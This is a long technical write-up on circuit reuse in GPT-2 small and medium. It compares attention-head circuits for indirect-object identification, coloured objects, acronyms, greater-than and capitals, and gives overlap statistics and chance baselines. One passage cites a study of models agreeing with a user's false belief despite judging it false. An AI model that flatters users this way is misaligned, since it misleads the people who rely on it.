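The clearest difference from GPT-2 small is in the negative movers. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to "Mary" and lower its score, which hurts the answer. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the repeated name, "John", and lowers its score, which helps. Since 19.1 attends to a different name from the other movers, the team expected it to rely on different signals. They patched paths into its queries and found that the heads that mattered most were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which is an inhibition head. They suggest that GPT-2 medium can control its two kinds of mover separately, perhaps because it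 is larger.

I doubt size is the whole explanation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that most suppresses the repeated name in each of three Pythia models, a separate family of language models. In the smallest, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, this head attends from the last token to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention 0.93. So a fairly small model can also have a head that helps in this way. But the paper selected the head by its total effect, so the head may work partly by influencing other heads, as inhibition heads do.

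GPT-2 medium also seems to have negative heads that hurt performance on IOI. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads that lower a word's score when it has already appeared in the text and earlier layers are predicting it. In GPT-2 medium, the two clearest examples are among the three heads that most reduce the right name's score in IOI. Head 19.1 is therefore probably not the model's only negative mover, although it is the one that matters for the comparison with coloured objects.

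### The coloured-objects circuit

The team then repeated the three rounds of path patching on coloured objects. The first round again found a large set of movers, which together contribute almost all of the logit difference. Head 15.14 contributes 28% and head 16.15 contributes 13%, by far the largest shares. Heads 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contribute significantly. All five are important movers in IOI. On coloured objects, they attend to the colours in the list, and the more they attend to a colour, the more they raise its score.

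In the second round, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 had the largest effect on the movers' queries, whereas in IOI the inhibition heads did. These three heads attend from the last token to the object in the question and the words around it, so they can supply the information that the question is about the pencil.

Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads, a term from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). That study examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Late heads in Chinchilla attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers patched paths into these heads' queries to find out how they select the letter. They gave the name "content gatherers" to three of the heads with the strongest effects, which attend from the last token to the end of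 the right answer's text.

The Chinchilla heads read the text of an answer, while the GPT-2 medium heads read the object in the question. In both models, though, middle-layer heads bring content to the last token, and later copying heads use it to determine where they attend. This arrangement may be fairly common, since Chinchilla is about 200 times larger than GPT-2 medium and the tasks differ.

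To test the role of the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues prevented them from attending from the last token to "pencil" in the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The model had been only about 16 percentage points above chance, so this removed nearly all of its advantage. Setting the heads' whole output to zero had a similar effect, so most of what they contribute to the choice seems to come from that one word.

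Blocking these heads' attention to "color" did not reduce accuracy. This doesn't show that the heads ignore the word, because the model can also use the earlier question and answer to predict a colour.

The effect of blocking "pencil" also depended on where the right colour came in the list. The five main movers attended less to it and more to the wrong colours when it came first or third, but not when it came second. GPT-2 medium has a bias towards certain positions in the list, and this bias may have more influence when the model lacks information about the question.

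In the third round, the team patched paths into the content gatherers' values. The largest effects came from duplicate-token and induction heads, including heads 6.4 and 9.3. Many of these heads were also important at this stage in IOI. This makes sense because prompts in both tasks repeat a word, "John" in IOI and "pencil" in coloured objects.

| Heads | In IOI | In coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
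| Duplicate-token and induction heads, including 6.4 and 9.3 | detect the repeated name | detect the repeated object |
| Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | steer the movers away from the repeated name | active, but give no useful signal |
| Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 | not part of the described process | bring the object in the question to the last token |
| Movers 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | copy the remaining name | copy a colour |
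| Negative mover 19.1 | lowers the repeated name | mostly attends to the first token of the prompt |

The two circuits therefore begin and end with many of the same heads but differ in the middle. In IOI, the middle heads read information about a repeated word and steer the movers away from it. In coloured objects, different middle heads read similar information and steer the movers towards the matching colour. The early heads can do the same job in both tasks because detecting a repeat is useful whether the repeated word leads to the right answer or the wrong one.

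Another difference between the tasks is that the repeated name in IOI is itself one of the candidates, while the repeated word in coloured objects is an object and the answer is the colour just before it. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation of "blue" can't include that the next word is "pencil". The movers might find "blue" by its position in the list, or earlier heads might have linked "blue" to "pencil" and passed the colour on. Path patching can't distinguish these possibilities.

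The count of 25 shared heads out of 32 uses the 2% threshold described earlier. How surprising it is depends partly on what the 32 includes. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no well-defined rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit. They compare the circuits in three matching steps, which makes counting easier. They also say that an analysis with other aims could produce a different number.

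A high overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that two tasks have a special connection. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing one task's circuit could harm a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit, because the circuits contained largely the same MLP layers. The comparison here covers only attention heads, so that explanation doesn't apply directly.

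### Four heads that don't help

The three inhibition heads are active in the coloured objects task, but they don't reliably inhibit the wrong colours. They tend to attend either to the answer from the earlier question or, fairly weakly, to the listed colours, splitting that attention among all three, including the right one.

Head 19.1 is less active. It attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is doing little. It typically gives less than 5% of its attention to the listed colours and the earlier answer, and contributes only about 1% of the logit difference. It still lowers the scores of the words it attends to, so it seems to have the same basic function as in IOI but to be mostly inactive here.

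Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads run too early. Inhibiting the other two colours requires information about which object the question refers to, and that information may not be fully available by layers 12 and 13. This is plausible, but the order of the layers doesn't rule out inhibition, because head 12.3 can read the output of 11.6 and 11.7, and the two inhibition heads in layer 13 can read the output of all three content gatherers. For the explanation to hold, the information must be too weak at that stage, or in a form that the inhibition heads can't use.

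A simpler possibility is that the inhibition heads rely on repetition, which would leave them nothing useful to inhibit in coloured objects, however late they ran. In IOI, repetition can identify the wrong answer, but in coloured objects no wrong colour is repeated within the list, and the repeated word points to the right colour.

### Forcing the heads to attend to the wrong colours

The team next tested whether these four heads could help if they attended to the right places. For each prompt, they made the three inhibition heads and 19.1 split their attention from the last token equally between the two wrong colours. In the pencil example, this meant 50% on "black" and 50% on "yellow". The rest of the model then ran as usual.

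| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention introduced no new mistakes, so it corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers. The gains from the two partial interventions, 28.5 and 31.9 percentage points, add up to 60.4, but forcing all four heads gained only 44.1. The two partial interventions therefore probably corrected many of the same prompts.

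The accuracy figures are weak evidence that GPT-2 medium uses inhibition in this task. The experimenters had to know the right colour to choose the two wrong ones, so the intervention had the answer built in. With only three candidates, lowering the scores of the two wrong ones leaves the right one on top. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so the rise to 78.1% mostly confirms that it can do this for colours as well as names.

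The result for the inhibition heads is harder to interpret, because they could either steer the movers, as in IOI, or lower the scores of the wrong colours directly. Head 12.3 does some of the latter in both tasks, since its output lowers the score of the word it attends to. After the intervention, the attention heads in layer 12 greatly raised the score of the right colour relative to the wrong ones before the movers had run. It is therefore uncertain whether the movers account for all of the rise to 81.5%.

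Merullo and colleagues recognised this problem and examined the movers directly. On the 496 prompts the model originally answered correctly, the intervention reduced the movers' attention to wrong colours by 8.7 percentage points on average. Their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Heads 16.15 and 19.15 changed especially strongly.

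These changes must come from the inhibition heads, not from 19.1. Four of the five main movers are in earlier layers than 19.1, and the fifth, 19.15, is in the same layer, so none of them can read its output. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, before all five movers. Attention to wrong colours also fell more than attention to the right one rose, as expected if the inhibition heads mainly reduce later heads' attention to particular tokens.

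The team also ranked all heads except the four they had forced, first by original direct effect on the logits and then by how much each head's contribution changed after the intervention. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69, so the heads that had the largest direct effects before the intervention tended to gain the most from it.

This supports the claim that the inhibition heads can influence the movers on a task with different words and sentence structure. But the movers are the heads that turn attention to a colour into a higher score, so any signal that helped them find the right colour would probably produce a similar correlation. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the movers are responding than of what kind of signal they receive.

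The forced heads also get their information differently than in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", where earlier heads have recorded the position of the first one. In this intervention, the heads attend directly to "black" and "yellow", which each appear only once in the list. The movers avoid the wrong answers in both cases, but the inhibition heads may be passing on different information, such as the colour's identity instead of its position.

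The experiment therefore shows that the inhibition heads can influence the movers in the coloured objects task, and that the model could benefit from this. In the unmodified model, the content gatherers mostly direct the movers' attention. The movers could reasonably be called reused, but the inhibition heads are better described as present and able to help.

### A task where inhibition heads work unprompted

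*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives better evidence that a model can use inhibition outside IOI on its own. It studied the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small on a "laundry list" task. Each prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. The inhibition heads attended strongly to the repeated objects and inhibited them without any intervention.

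The same heads are active in ordinary web text, mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating something. For example, they attend from a comma to items that have already appeared. The team designed the laundry list task to activate these heads, so it isn't an independent sample of the model's behaviour. Even so, the repeated items are the wrong answers in both this task and IOI, which fits the idea that inhibition fails in coloured objects because repetition gives the wrong cue.

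To test the signal between inhibition heads and movers more precisely, the study also used the weights of the inhibition heads to identify a few directions in the residual stream that carry most of the signal to head 9.9, one of the main movers in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, moving the output of head 8.10 along one of these directions made 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what that name was. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

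On the laundry list task, they set three of these directions according to the position of the right answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The improvement shrank for longer lists because the regions that select each position became smaller and more fragmented.

This intervention also relied on knowing the answer, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model could have solved those prompts by itself. It is still a cleaner test of steering than the one on coloured objects, because the signal depended only on the answer's position and not on the words in the prompt. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from directly lowering the scores of particular wrong answers. However, the intervention was on GPT-2 small, and heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 in GPT-2 medium may not carry the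 same kind of signal.

### Errors that come from other heads

Better inhibition would not fix every problem with coloured objects. Head 19.15, one of the five main movers, is unusually sensitive to "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". It attends to "brown" and raises that word's score even when the word appears only in the earlier question. Merullo and colleagues report that this preference caused a large portion of the errors.

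A mover head doesn't copy every word equally well. Head 19.15 has a positive average effect on coloured objects, so path patching includes it in the circuit, and it has a similar role in IOI. But it sometimes promotes a colour that isn't in the prompt's list of objects. A list of shared heads can't show this, or the model's bias towards certain positions in the list of objects, which also causes errors.

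### How the team chose the task

Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured objects task because they knew it from earlier work and noticed that it seemed to require the same strategy as IOI, selecting one answer from several candidates in the text. They had not traced a full circuit for any other task when they prepared the comparison.

This makes 78% a poor estimate of how much two GPT-2 circuits normally overlap. A task with no visible similarity to IOI would probably have shown a smaller overlap. The team's follow-up work on the same model supports this, since the circuits for greater-than and for naming capital cities both had less in common with IOI.

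The choice is less of a problem for the claim that knowing one circuit can help predict another. The team saw a similarity between the tasks, expected similar components and largely found them. They also used their knowledge of IOI to choose which four heads to adjust. Predicting the overlap for several new pairs of tasks before tracing their circuits would be a stronger test.

### The same comparison in larger models

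The team also ran a preliminary comparison in GPT-2 Large (720 heads) and GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads). They did only the first round of path patching, from heads to the logits, and compared the ten most important heads for each task.

| Model | Shared heads among the top ten for each task | What the team found about their function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17 | all five are movers in both tasks |
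| GPT-2 XL | none | five of the top IOI heads behave similarly in both tasks |

Five shared heads is a large overlap for GPT-2 Large, since two random sets of ten would usually share none. The GPT-2 XL result is what random selection would normally give. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes to an answer, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

A stricter cut-off may explain part of the difference. The 2% threshold used for GPT-2 medium would keep about 14 heads at each stage in GPT-2 Large and 24 in GPT-2 XL, but the lists for these larger models include only the top ten. Some mover heads could be important for both tasks but miss one of the lists.

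However, the cut-off is probably not the only reason. In GPT-2 XL, nine of the top ten IOI heads are in layer 35 or later, while eight of the top ten coloured-objects heads are in layer 33 or earlier. Much of the direct effect on the output seems to come from different layers in the two tasks.

The team then checked whether the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL play a similar role in the coloured-objects task. Heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 act as movers in both tasks, and 39.9 acts as a negative mover in both. These heads are not important enough to be on the coloured-objects list, but they respond to colours much as they respond to names. Two tasks can therefore have no top heads in common even though some heads work the same way in both.

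Tigges et al. (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar pattern within individual tasks. As a model trains, different heads can take over the same function while the overall algorithm stays the same, and the algorithms and types of component can also recur in models of different sizes. This makes it more plausible that GPT-2 XL uses mover heads for both tasks without using the same ones. It doesn't establish that the two full circuits are similar, because the comparison in GPT-2 XL covered only the heads that act directly on the output, not the components that influence those heads.

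## Which heads recur, and how much overlap chance would give

The four circuits in GPT-2 small contain 39 different heads. Ten of these are in two circuits, and none is in three. A blank cell in the table means the head is not in any published list for that circuit.

| Head | IOI | Acronyms | Greater-than | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | duplicate-token head | | acts at the start year, job unknown | |
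| 2.2 | previous-token head | previous-token head | | |
| 4.11 | previous-token head | previous-token head | | |
| 5.5 | induction head | | carries the start year to the end | |
| 5.8 | fuzzy induction head | carries information to the last token | | |
| 6.9 | induction head | | carries the start year to the end | |
| 8.11 | | main letter mover | carries the start year to the end | |
| 9.7 | backup name mover | | | reads "is" and helps produce the pronoun |
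| 9.9 | name mover | letter mover | | |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | letter mover | | |

Nine of the ten heads are on the IOI list, partly because that list is much longer than the others. A blank in the pronoun column is only weak evidence that a head is not in that circuit, because the published text names just five heads from a larger graph.

In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits for IOI, coloured objects, greater-than and naming capital cities. In the capitals task, the model should complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. They used 200 pairs of prompts about different countries, drawn from 47 countries whose names and capitals are single tokens. Nine MLPs build up information about the country, and seven heads then attend to the country from the last token and raise the score of its capital.

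| Head | IOI | Coloured objects | Greater-than | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 | induction heads | induction heads | attend to the start year | |
| 14.14 | mover | mover | attends to the start year | |
| 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 | movers | movers | | |
| 16.2, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 | movers | movers | | read the country and promote its capital |

These are the 12 heads that the paper's text places in more than one circuit. Heads 15.14 and 17.4 also contribute to capitals, but too weakly for the team to include them in that circuit. Duplicate-token head 6.4 and induction head 9.3 are probably in the IOI circuit as well as the coloured-objects one. The text doesn't name them as IOI heads, but it does say that duplicate-token and induction heads overlap heavily between the two tasks.

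Eight of the 12 heads are in three circuits. This is less striking given that the IOI and coloured-objects circuits are so similar that a head shared with one is usually shared with the other.

### Recurrence by type of head

| Type | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Mover | 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, each in two tasks | five in three tasks, four in two |
| Inhibition | none | none |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, in two tasks | 6.4, probably in two |
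| Induction | 5.5, 5.8 and 6.9, each in two tasks | 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 in three tasks; 9.3 probably in two |
| Previous-token | 2.2 and 4.11, each in two tasks | not traced |
| Negative mover | none | none |

In GPT-2 small, both previous-token heads and three of the four induction heads on the IOI list recur, but only one of the three main name movers does. The simplest heads therefore recur most often. Their recurrence is also the easiest to explain without a special link between tasks, because attending to the previous token or detecting a repeated one is of some use in most text.

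None of the four S-inhibition heads recurs in the other three GPT-2 small circuits, but four heads are too few to show a difference between head types. Those three circuits contain 22 different heads between them, and four heads chosen at random would include none of the 22 about half the time. The patching experiments are better evidence that S-inhibition heads play little part in acronyms than their absence from the acronym circuit.

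### Two measures of overlap

Researchers can divide the number of shared heads by several different totals. Intersection over union divides it by the number of heads in either circuit. For circuits $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Another measure is the share of the smaller circuit that is also in the larger one:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

The IOI list has 26 heads and the acronym list has 8. They share 5, which is 17% of the 29 heads in their union (intersection over union) and 63% of the smaller circuit. How similar the two tasks appear therefore depends heavily on which measure is reported.

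Both measures are misleading when the circuits differ in size. Even if all eight acronym heads were on the IOI list, intersection over union would be only 8/26, or 31%. The share of the smaller circuit rises as the larger list gets longer, and a list of all 144 heads would contain 100% of any circuit.

The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report between the IOI and coloured-objects circuits is an intersection over union. They describe the IOI circuit as using three inhibition heads and a negative mover head where the coloured-objects circuit uses three content gatherer heads. If these are the only differences, the circuits share 25 of 32 heads, and the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the coloured-objects circuit 28.

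These sizes don't fit the paper's description of its threshold. The top 2% of heads at each of three stages would be at most 24 heads per circuit, fewer than the 25 the circuits reportedly share. The team may have applied the threshold differently than the text describes. The text also names only about half of the shared heads, so readers can't use it to check the count.

In the figure of 3/18 for greater-than and IOI in GPT-2 medium, the denominator is the size of the greater-than circuit alone, including MLPs. The 3 omits head 14.14, which the paper lists among the IOI movers, so the table below counts four shared heads. The table counts only heads, to make all the comparisons comparable. It omits pronouns because the list of heads is too incomplete.

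| Circuits | Model | Heads in each | Shared | Intersection over union | Share of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and coloured objects | medium | 29 and 28 | 25 | 78% | 89% |
| IOI and capitals | medium | 29 and 7 | 4 | 13% | 57% |
| IOI and greater-than | medium | 29 and 9 | 4 | 12% | 44% |
| IOI and acronyms | small | 26 and 8 | 5 | 17% | 63% |
| IOI and greater-than | small | 26 and 10 | 3 | 9% | 30% |
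| Acronyms and greater-than | small | 8 and 10 | 1 | 6% | 13% |

IOI and coloured objects overlap most by either measure. Merullo and colleagues report the capitals circuit's overlap with IOI as 4 of 16 components, or 25%, but the circuit shares more than half of its heads, so the choice of denominator can matter a lot. In another appendix, they write that preliminary work on capitals found "virtually no overlap" with IOI, which isn't true of the heads in the circuit they later traced.

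### What a random list would share

Neither measure shows whether an overlap is larger than expected by chance. The IOI list contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, so a random head has an 18% chance of being on it. The acronym circuit shares five of its eight heads with IOI, while eight random heads would share $8 \times 26/144 = 1.44$ on average.

The chance of sharing at least $k$ heads follows from counting the possible lists. If the model has $N$ heads, one circuit has $K$ and the other has $n$, then

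$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Here $\binom{K}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ heads from $K$. GPT-2 small has about 3.76 trillion possible sets of eight heads. About 19.2 billion of these share five or more heads with the IOI circuit, so a set chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of overlapping that much.

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because IOI and acronyms have the largest overlap of the six possible pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small. Multiplying by six to account for choosing that pair raises the figure to about 3%.

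If the heads in all four lists were chosen at random, about five would appear in two or more circuits. Ten actually do, and most of the excess comes from the overlap between IOI and acronyms. Random selection would put a head in three circuits only about once in every four or five tries, so the lack of such a head in GPT-2 small isn't evidence against reuse.

### Matching the baseline by layer

Drawing heads at random from the whole model assumes that a circuit is equally likely to use any layer, which isn't realistic. Heads that write an answer tend to be in late layers because they depend on the output of earlier heads to determine it. Two unrelated tasks could therefore both use many late heads and share more heads than two lists drawn at random from all 12 layers.

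For this reason, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used a stricter test. The study identified the heads that matter most when a model is under pressure to agree with a user's false belief, and those that matter most when it judges a false statement. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, while chance would give about one. Pandey then shuffled the head labels within each layer, which keeps the number of important heads in every layer the same. In each of the eight models tested this way, the real overlap was larger than in any of 10,000 shuffles.

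The same idea is easy to apply to acronyms because the eight heads are all in different layers. The baseline randomly picks one of the 12 heads in each of those layers.

| Layer | Acronym head | IOI heads in the layer | Chance that a random head is on the IOI list | Is the acronym head on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 1/12 | yes |
| 4 | 4.11 | 1 | 1/12 | yes |
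| 5 | 5.8 | 3 | 3/12 | yes |
| 8 | 8.11 | 2 | 2/12 | no |
| 9 | 9.9 | 4 | 4/12 | yes |
| 10 | 10.10 | 6 | 6/12 | yes |
| 11 | 11.4 | 3 | 3/12 | no |

The chances add up to 20/12, so a list matched by layer would share 1.67 heads on average instead of 1.44. Multiplying out the combinations gives a 0.7% chance of sharing five or more. Matching by layer therefore makes little difference to the result.

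How surprising a match is depends on its layer. Half of the heads in layer 10 are on the IOI list, so a head chosen at random from that layer has a 50% chance of matching, and the match at 10.10 is unsurprising. The matches at 2.2 and 4.11 are more surprising because each is the only IOI head in its layer.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found the acronym heads in two groups of four, and the two groups give quite different results:

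| Acronym heads | Shared with IOI | Chance of at least this many, whole model | Chance, matched by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter movers (8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4) | 2 of 4 | 15% | 37% |
| Heads found by changing the previous words (1.0, 2.2, 4.11, 5.8) | 3 of 4 | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The letter movers contribute most to the answer, but their overlap with IOI is well within what chance would give. The statistical evidence comes mostly from the other group, whose heads affect the answer much less, though groups of four are too small for firm conclusions. The 0.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the two tasks share their copying heads.

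Even a layer-matched baseline treats all heads within a layer as interchangeable. Some heads probably matter in many tasks, so two unrelated circuits could share more heads than this baseline predicts. Pandey found signs of this when comparing tasks about false statements with unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, where the overlap was four to seven times what chance would give.

That range is a poor benchmark for the overlap between IOI and acronyms, which is 3.5 times chance. The IOI list includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so the ratio can't exceed 144/26, or about 5.5. Circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model would be a better comparison, and greater-than comes closest to that here.

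### The effect of the backup heads

A longer list of heads produces more matches by chance, so the eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues selected using an arbitrary cut-off, could be inflating the overlap. Removing them also removes a real match, head 10.10.

The table repeats the acronym comparison with four versions of the IOI list. One version drops all the backup heads except the four that behave like ordinary name movers. The shortest is the 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues tested as a simpler alternative.

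| Version of the IOI list | Heads | Shared with acronyms | Expected, whole model | Chance | Expected, matched by layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 26 | 5 | 1.44 | 0.5% | 1.67 | 0.7% |
| Only the four typical backup heads | 22 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.2% | 1.33 | 0.2% |
| No backup heads | 18 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.9% | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| Simpler circuit | 13 | 3 | 0.72 | 2.5% | 0.67 | 2.0% |

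The number of shared heads falls from five to three, but the overlap remains larger than expected by chance in every version. The result for acronyms therefore doesn't depend on the backup heads.

The only head shared by the IOI and pronoun lists is 9.7, a backup head, so the lists don't overlap if backup heads are excluded. Even with backup heads included, an overlap of one head could easily be chance, because five random heads would share at least one with the full IOI list 64% of the time.

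### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

The table reports tests of both the seven-head and ten-head versions of the circuit that Hanna and colleagues give. It leaves out the MLPs because the IOI list contains only heads.

| Greater-than list | IOI list | Shared | Expected, whole model | Chance | Expected, matched by layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | all 26 | 3 | 1.81 | 26% | 1.92 | 29% |
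| 10 heads | 18, no backup heads | 3 | 1.25 | 11% | 1.75 | 24% |
| 7 heads | all 26 | 2 | 1.26 | 37% | 1.42 | 43% |
| 7 heads | 18, no backup heads | 2 | 0.88 | 21% | 1.25 | 36% |

All four versions are consistent with chance. The layer-matched baseline matters more here, particularly when the backup heads are excluded. Five of the ten greater-than heads are in layers 0 and 5, which also contain five of the 18 remaining IOI heads. Drawing random heads from the whole model ignores this and makes the overlap look more unusual than it is.

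A single head can change these figures considerably. If the greater-than paper's figure captions were right and the circuit contained 8.10 instead of 8.11, the ten-head list would share four heads with the full IOI list instead of three. Ten heads drawn at random from the whole model have an 8% chance of sharing at least four heads with that list, and a 26% chance of sharing at least three.

The greater-than and acronyms circuits share one head, 8.11, which is also unsurprising. Random lists would share 0.56 heads on average, and at least one head 45% of the time. When the random lists are matched by layer, those figures fall to 0.42 and 36%.

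The number of shared heads is consistent with chance, so it can't establish a connection between the circuits. The heads may still be shared for a reason, since 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and the greater-than prompt contains a pattern that suits them. Any evidence for a connection has to come from what the heads do.

### The same comparisons in GPT-2 medium

If the IOI circuit has 29 of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, it includes less than 8% of the model's heads, compared with 18% in GPT-2 small. The same number of shared heads is therefore less likely to occur by chance in the larger model.

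Random lists of 29 and 28 heads would share about two, so chance can't explain the 25 heads that the IOI and coloured objects circuits share. The text doesn't list every head, so the random lists can't be matched exactly to the circuits by layer. But even if only 100 heads in the model were ever likely to be in a circuit, the two lists would share about eight on average, still far fewer than 25.

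Greater-than shares more heads with IOI than a random draw from the whole model would predict, although Merullo and colleagues present it as an example of very low overlap. Nine random heads would share 0.68 with IOI on average. They would share four or more only about 0.3% of the time, and three or more, the number the paper counts, only 2.4% of the time. For coloured objects, the chance of sharing four or more is 0.2%. The overlap is low by intersection over union but still above chance, mostly because of the three induction heads, which respond to the repeated token in all three prompts.

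Capitals is a more interesting case, because its prompt has no such repetition and the shared heads are all movers. Seven heads chosen at random would include 0.53 IOI heads on average, and the chance of including four or more is under 0.1%. This baseline understates how much overlap chance would give, because the seven capitals heads are all in layers 14 to 21, where most of the movers are. A much stricter baseline draws only from those eight layers and assumes that they contain every IOI head except the three inhibition heads and the three named induction heads, which are known to be in earlier layers. The expected overlap then rises to about 1.3 heads, and the chance of sharing four or more is still only 2%.

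## Comparisons across many tasks with automated methods

The teams that traced circuits by hand used different contrast prompts, search methods and cut-offs, so some differences between their lists of heads may come from those choices. Automated methods reduce this problem because a researcher can run the same procedure with the same cut-off on a dozen tasks. Most of these methods score connections, called edges, instead of heads, so their overlap figures can't be compared directly with the shares of heads in the hand-traced lists.

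### How edge attribution patching works

An edge runs from the output of one component (the sender) to the input of a later one (the receiver). Patching an edge directly shows how much it affects the answer's score, but this takes a separate run of the model for each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges with two forward runs and one backward run. For each edge, it takes the difference between the sender's outputs on the normal and altered prompts and multiplies it by the gradient at the receiver, which measures how much the score would change if the receiver's input changed very slightly.

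This shortcut fails when a small change to the receiver's input has no effect but a large one does. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, write the score of the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

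$$s_{i \to j} \approx \Delta h_i \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \nabla_{h_j}\, m\!\left(\tilde{x} + \frac{k}{T}(x-\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the input vectors for the normal and altered prompts. $\Delta h_i$ is the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts, $m$ is the task's score, such as a logit difference, and $T$ is the number of blends. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges, for example the top 5%.

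The averaging in EAP-IG matters a lot for IOI. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared EAP and EAP-IG on seven variants of the task in GPT-2 small. On its faithfulness scale, a score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model in which every edge carries values from the altered prompt. The EAP circuits scored below 0.3 on six of the seven variants, and one scored −0.85. The EAP-IG circuits scored between 0.52 and 0.85.

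EAP-IG applies the same procedure to every task, but researchers have to write altered prompts for each one. The contrast between the original and altered prompts can therefore still hide some components.

### How much the circuit for a single task varies

The overlap between two tasks' circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much a single task's circuit varies with the prompt. Two studies of IOI in GPT-2 small found very different amounts of variation.

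In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) took the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced and tested it on prompts that should defeat its strategy, such as ones that repeat the right name as well as the wrong one. The model still reused every component in the circuit and only added some edges. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for one prompt variant and 85% for another.

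Rai and colleagues instead ran EAP-IG separately on each of their variants and kept the top 5% of edges, or about 1,600. The table shows the intersection over union for pairs of the resulting circuits. Because the circuits are the same size, this can be converted into the share of one circuit's edges that are also in the other.

| Circuits compared | Intersection over union | Share of one circuit's edges in the other |
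|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same set of prompts (a general reference value) | 0.58 | 73% |
| IOI with different name orders or in the passive, GPT-2 small | 0.57 on average | 73% |
| IOI with two people, a third person or an extra clause, GPT-2 small | 0.54 on average | 70% |
| IOI with names and with letters, GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 46% |
| Two random sets of edges | 0.026 | 5% |

The top row explains much of the gap between the studies. When two sets of prompts were of the same kind, the circuits shared only 73% of their edges, less than Nainani and colleagues found for prompts of different kinds. A search that must select 1,600 edges will probably include many that barely matter, and these can easily change from one sample to the next. Nainani and colleagues worked with a much smaller circuit whose parts already had known roles. Their result therefore better reflects the core of the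 circuit, while the lower figures also include variation in edges that may hardly affect the answer.

Changing the name order, voice or number of people doesn't clearly change the circuit, since the average overlaps are close to the reference value. However, one pair of IOI variants reached an overlap of 0.79, so the reference value isn't a strict ceiling.

Replacing names with letters made a bigger difference. The names become "Person X" and "Person Y", so the prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person" and the answer is "Y". GPT-2 small gets 99.8% of these right, so the low overlap is not due to the model failing at the task. The model may, however, be solving a somewhat different problem, because the last word is now "Person", which has appeared several times before, each time followed by a letter. This gives induction heads a strong cue that ordinary IOI prompts don't have at the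 last token.

Rai and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one variant could perform another. The name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on the name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Both differences are well above the four points the team would expect from sampling noise. This was the only one of the seven pairs of GPT-2 IOI variants where transfer failed in both directions, and in the other six it failed in one.

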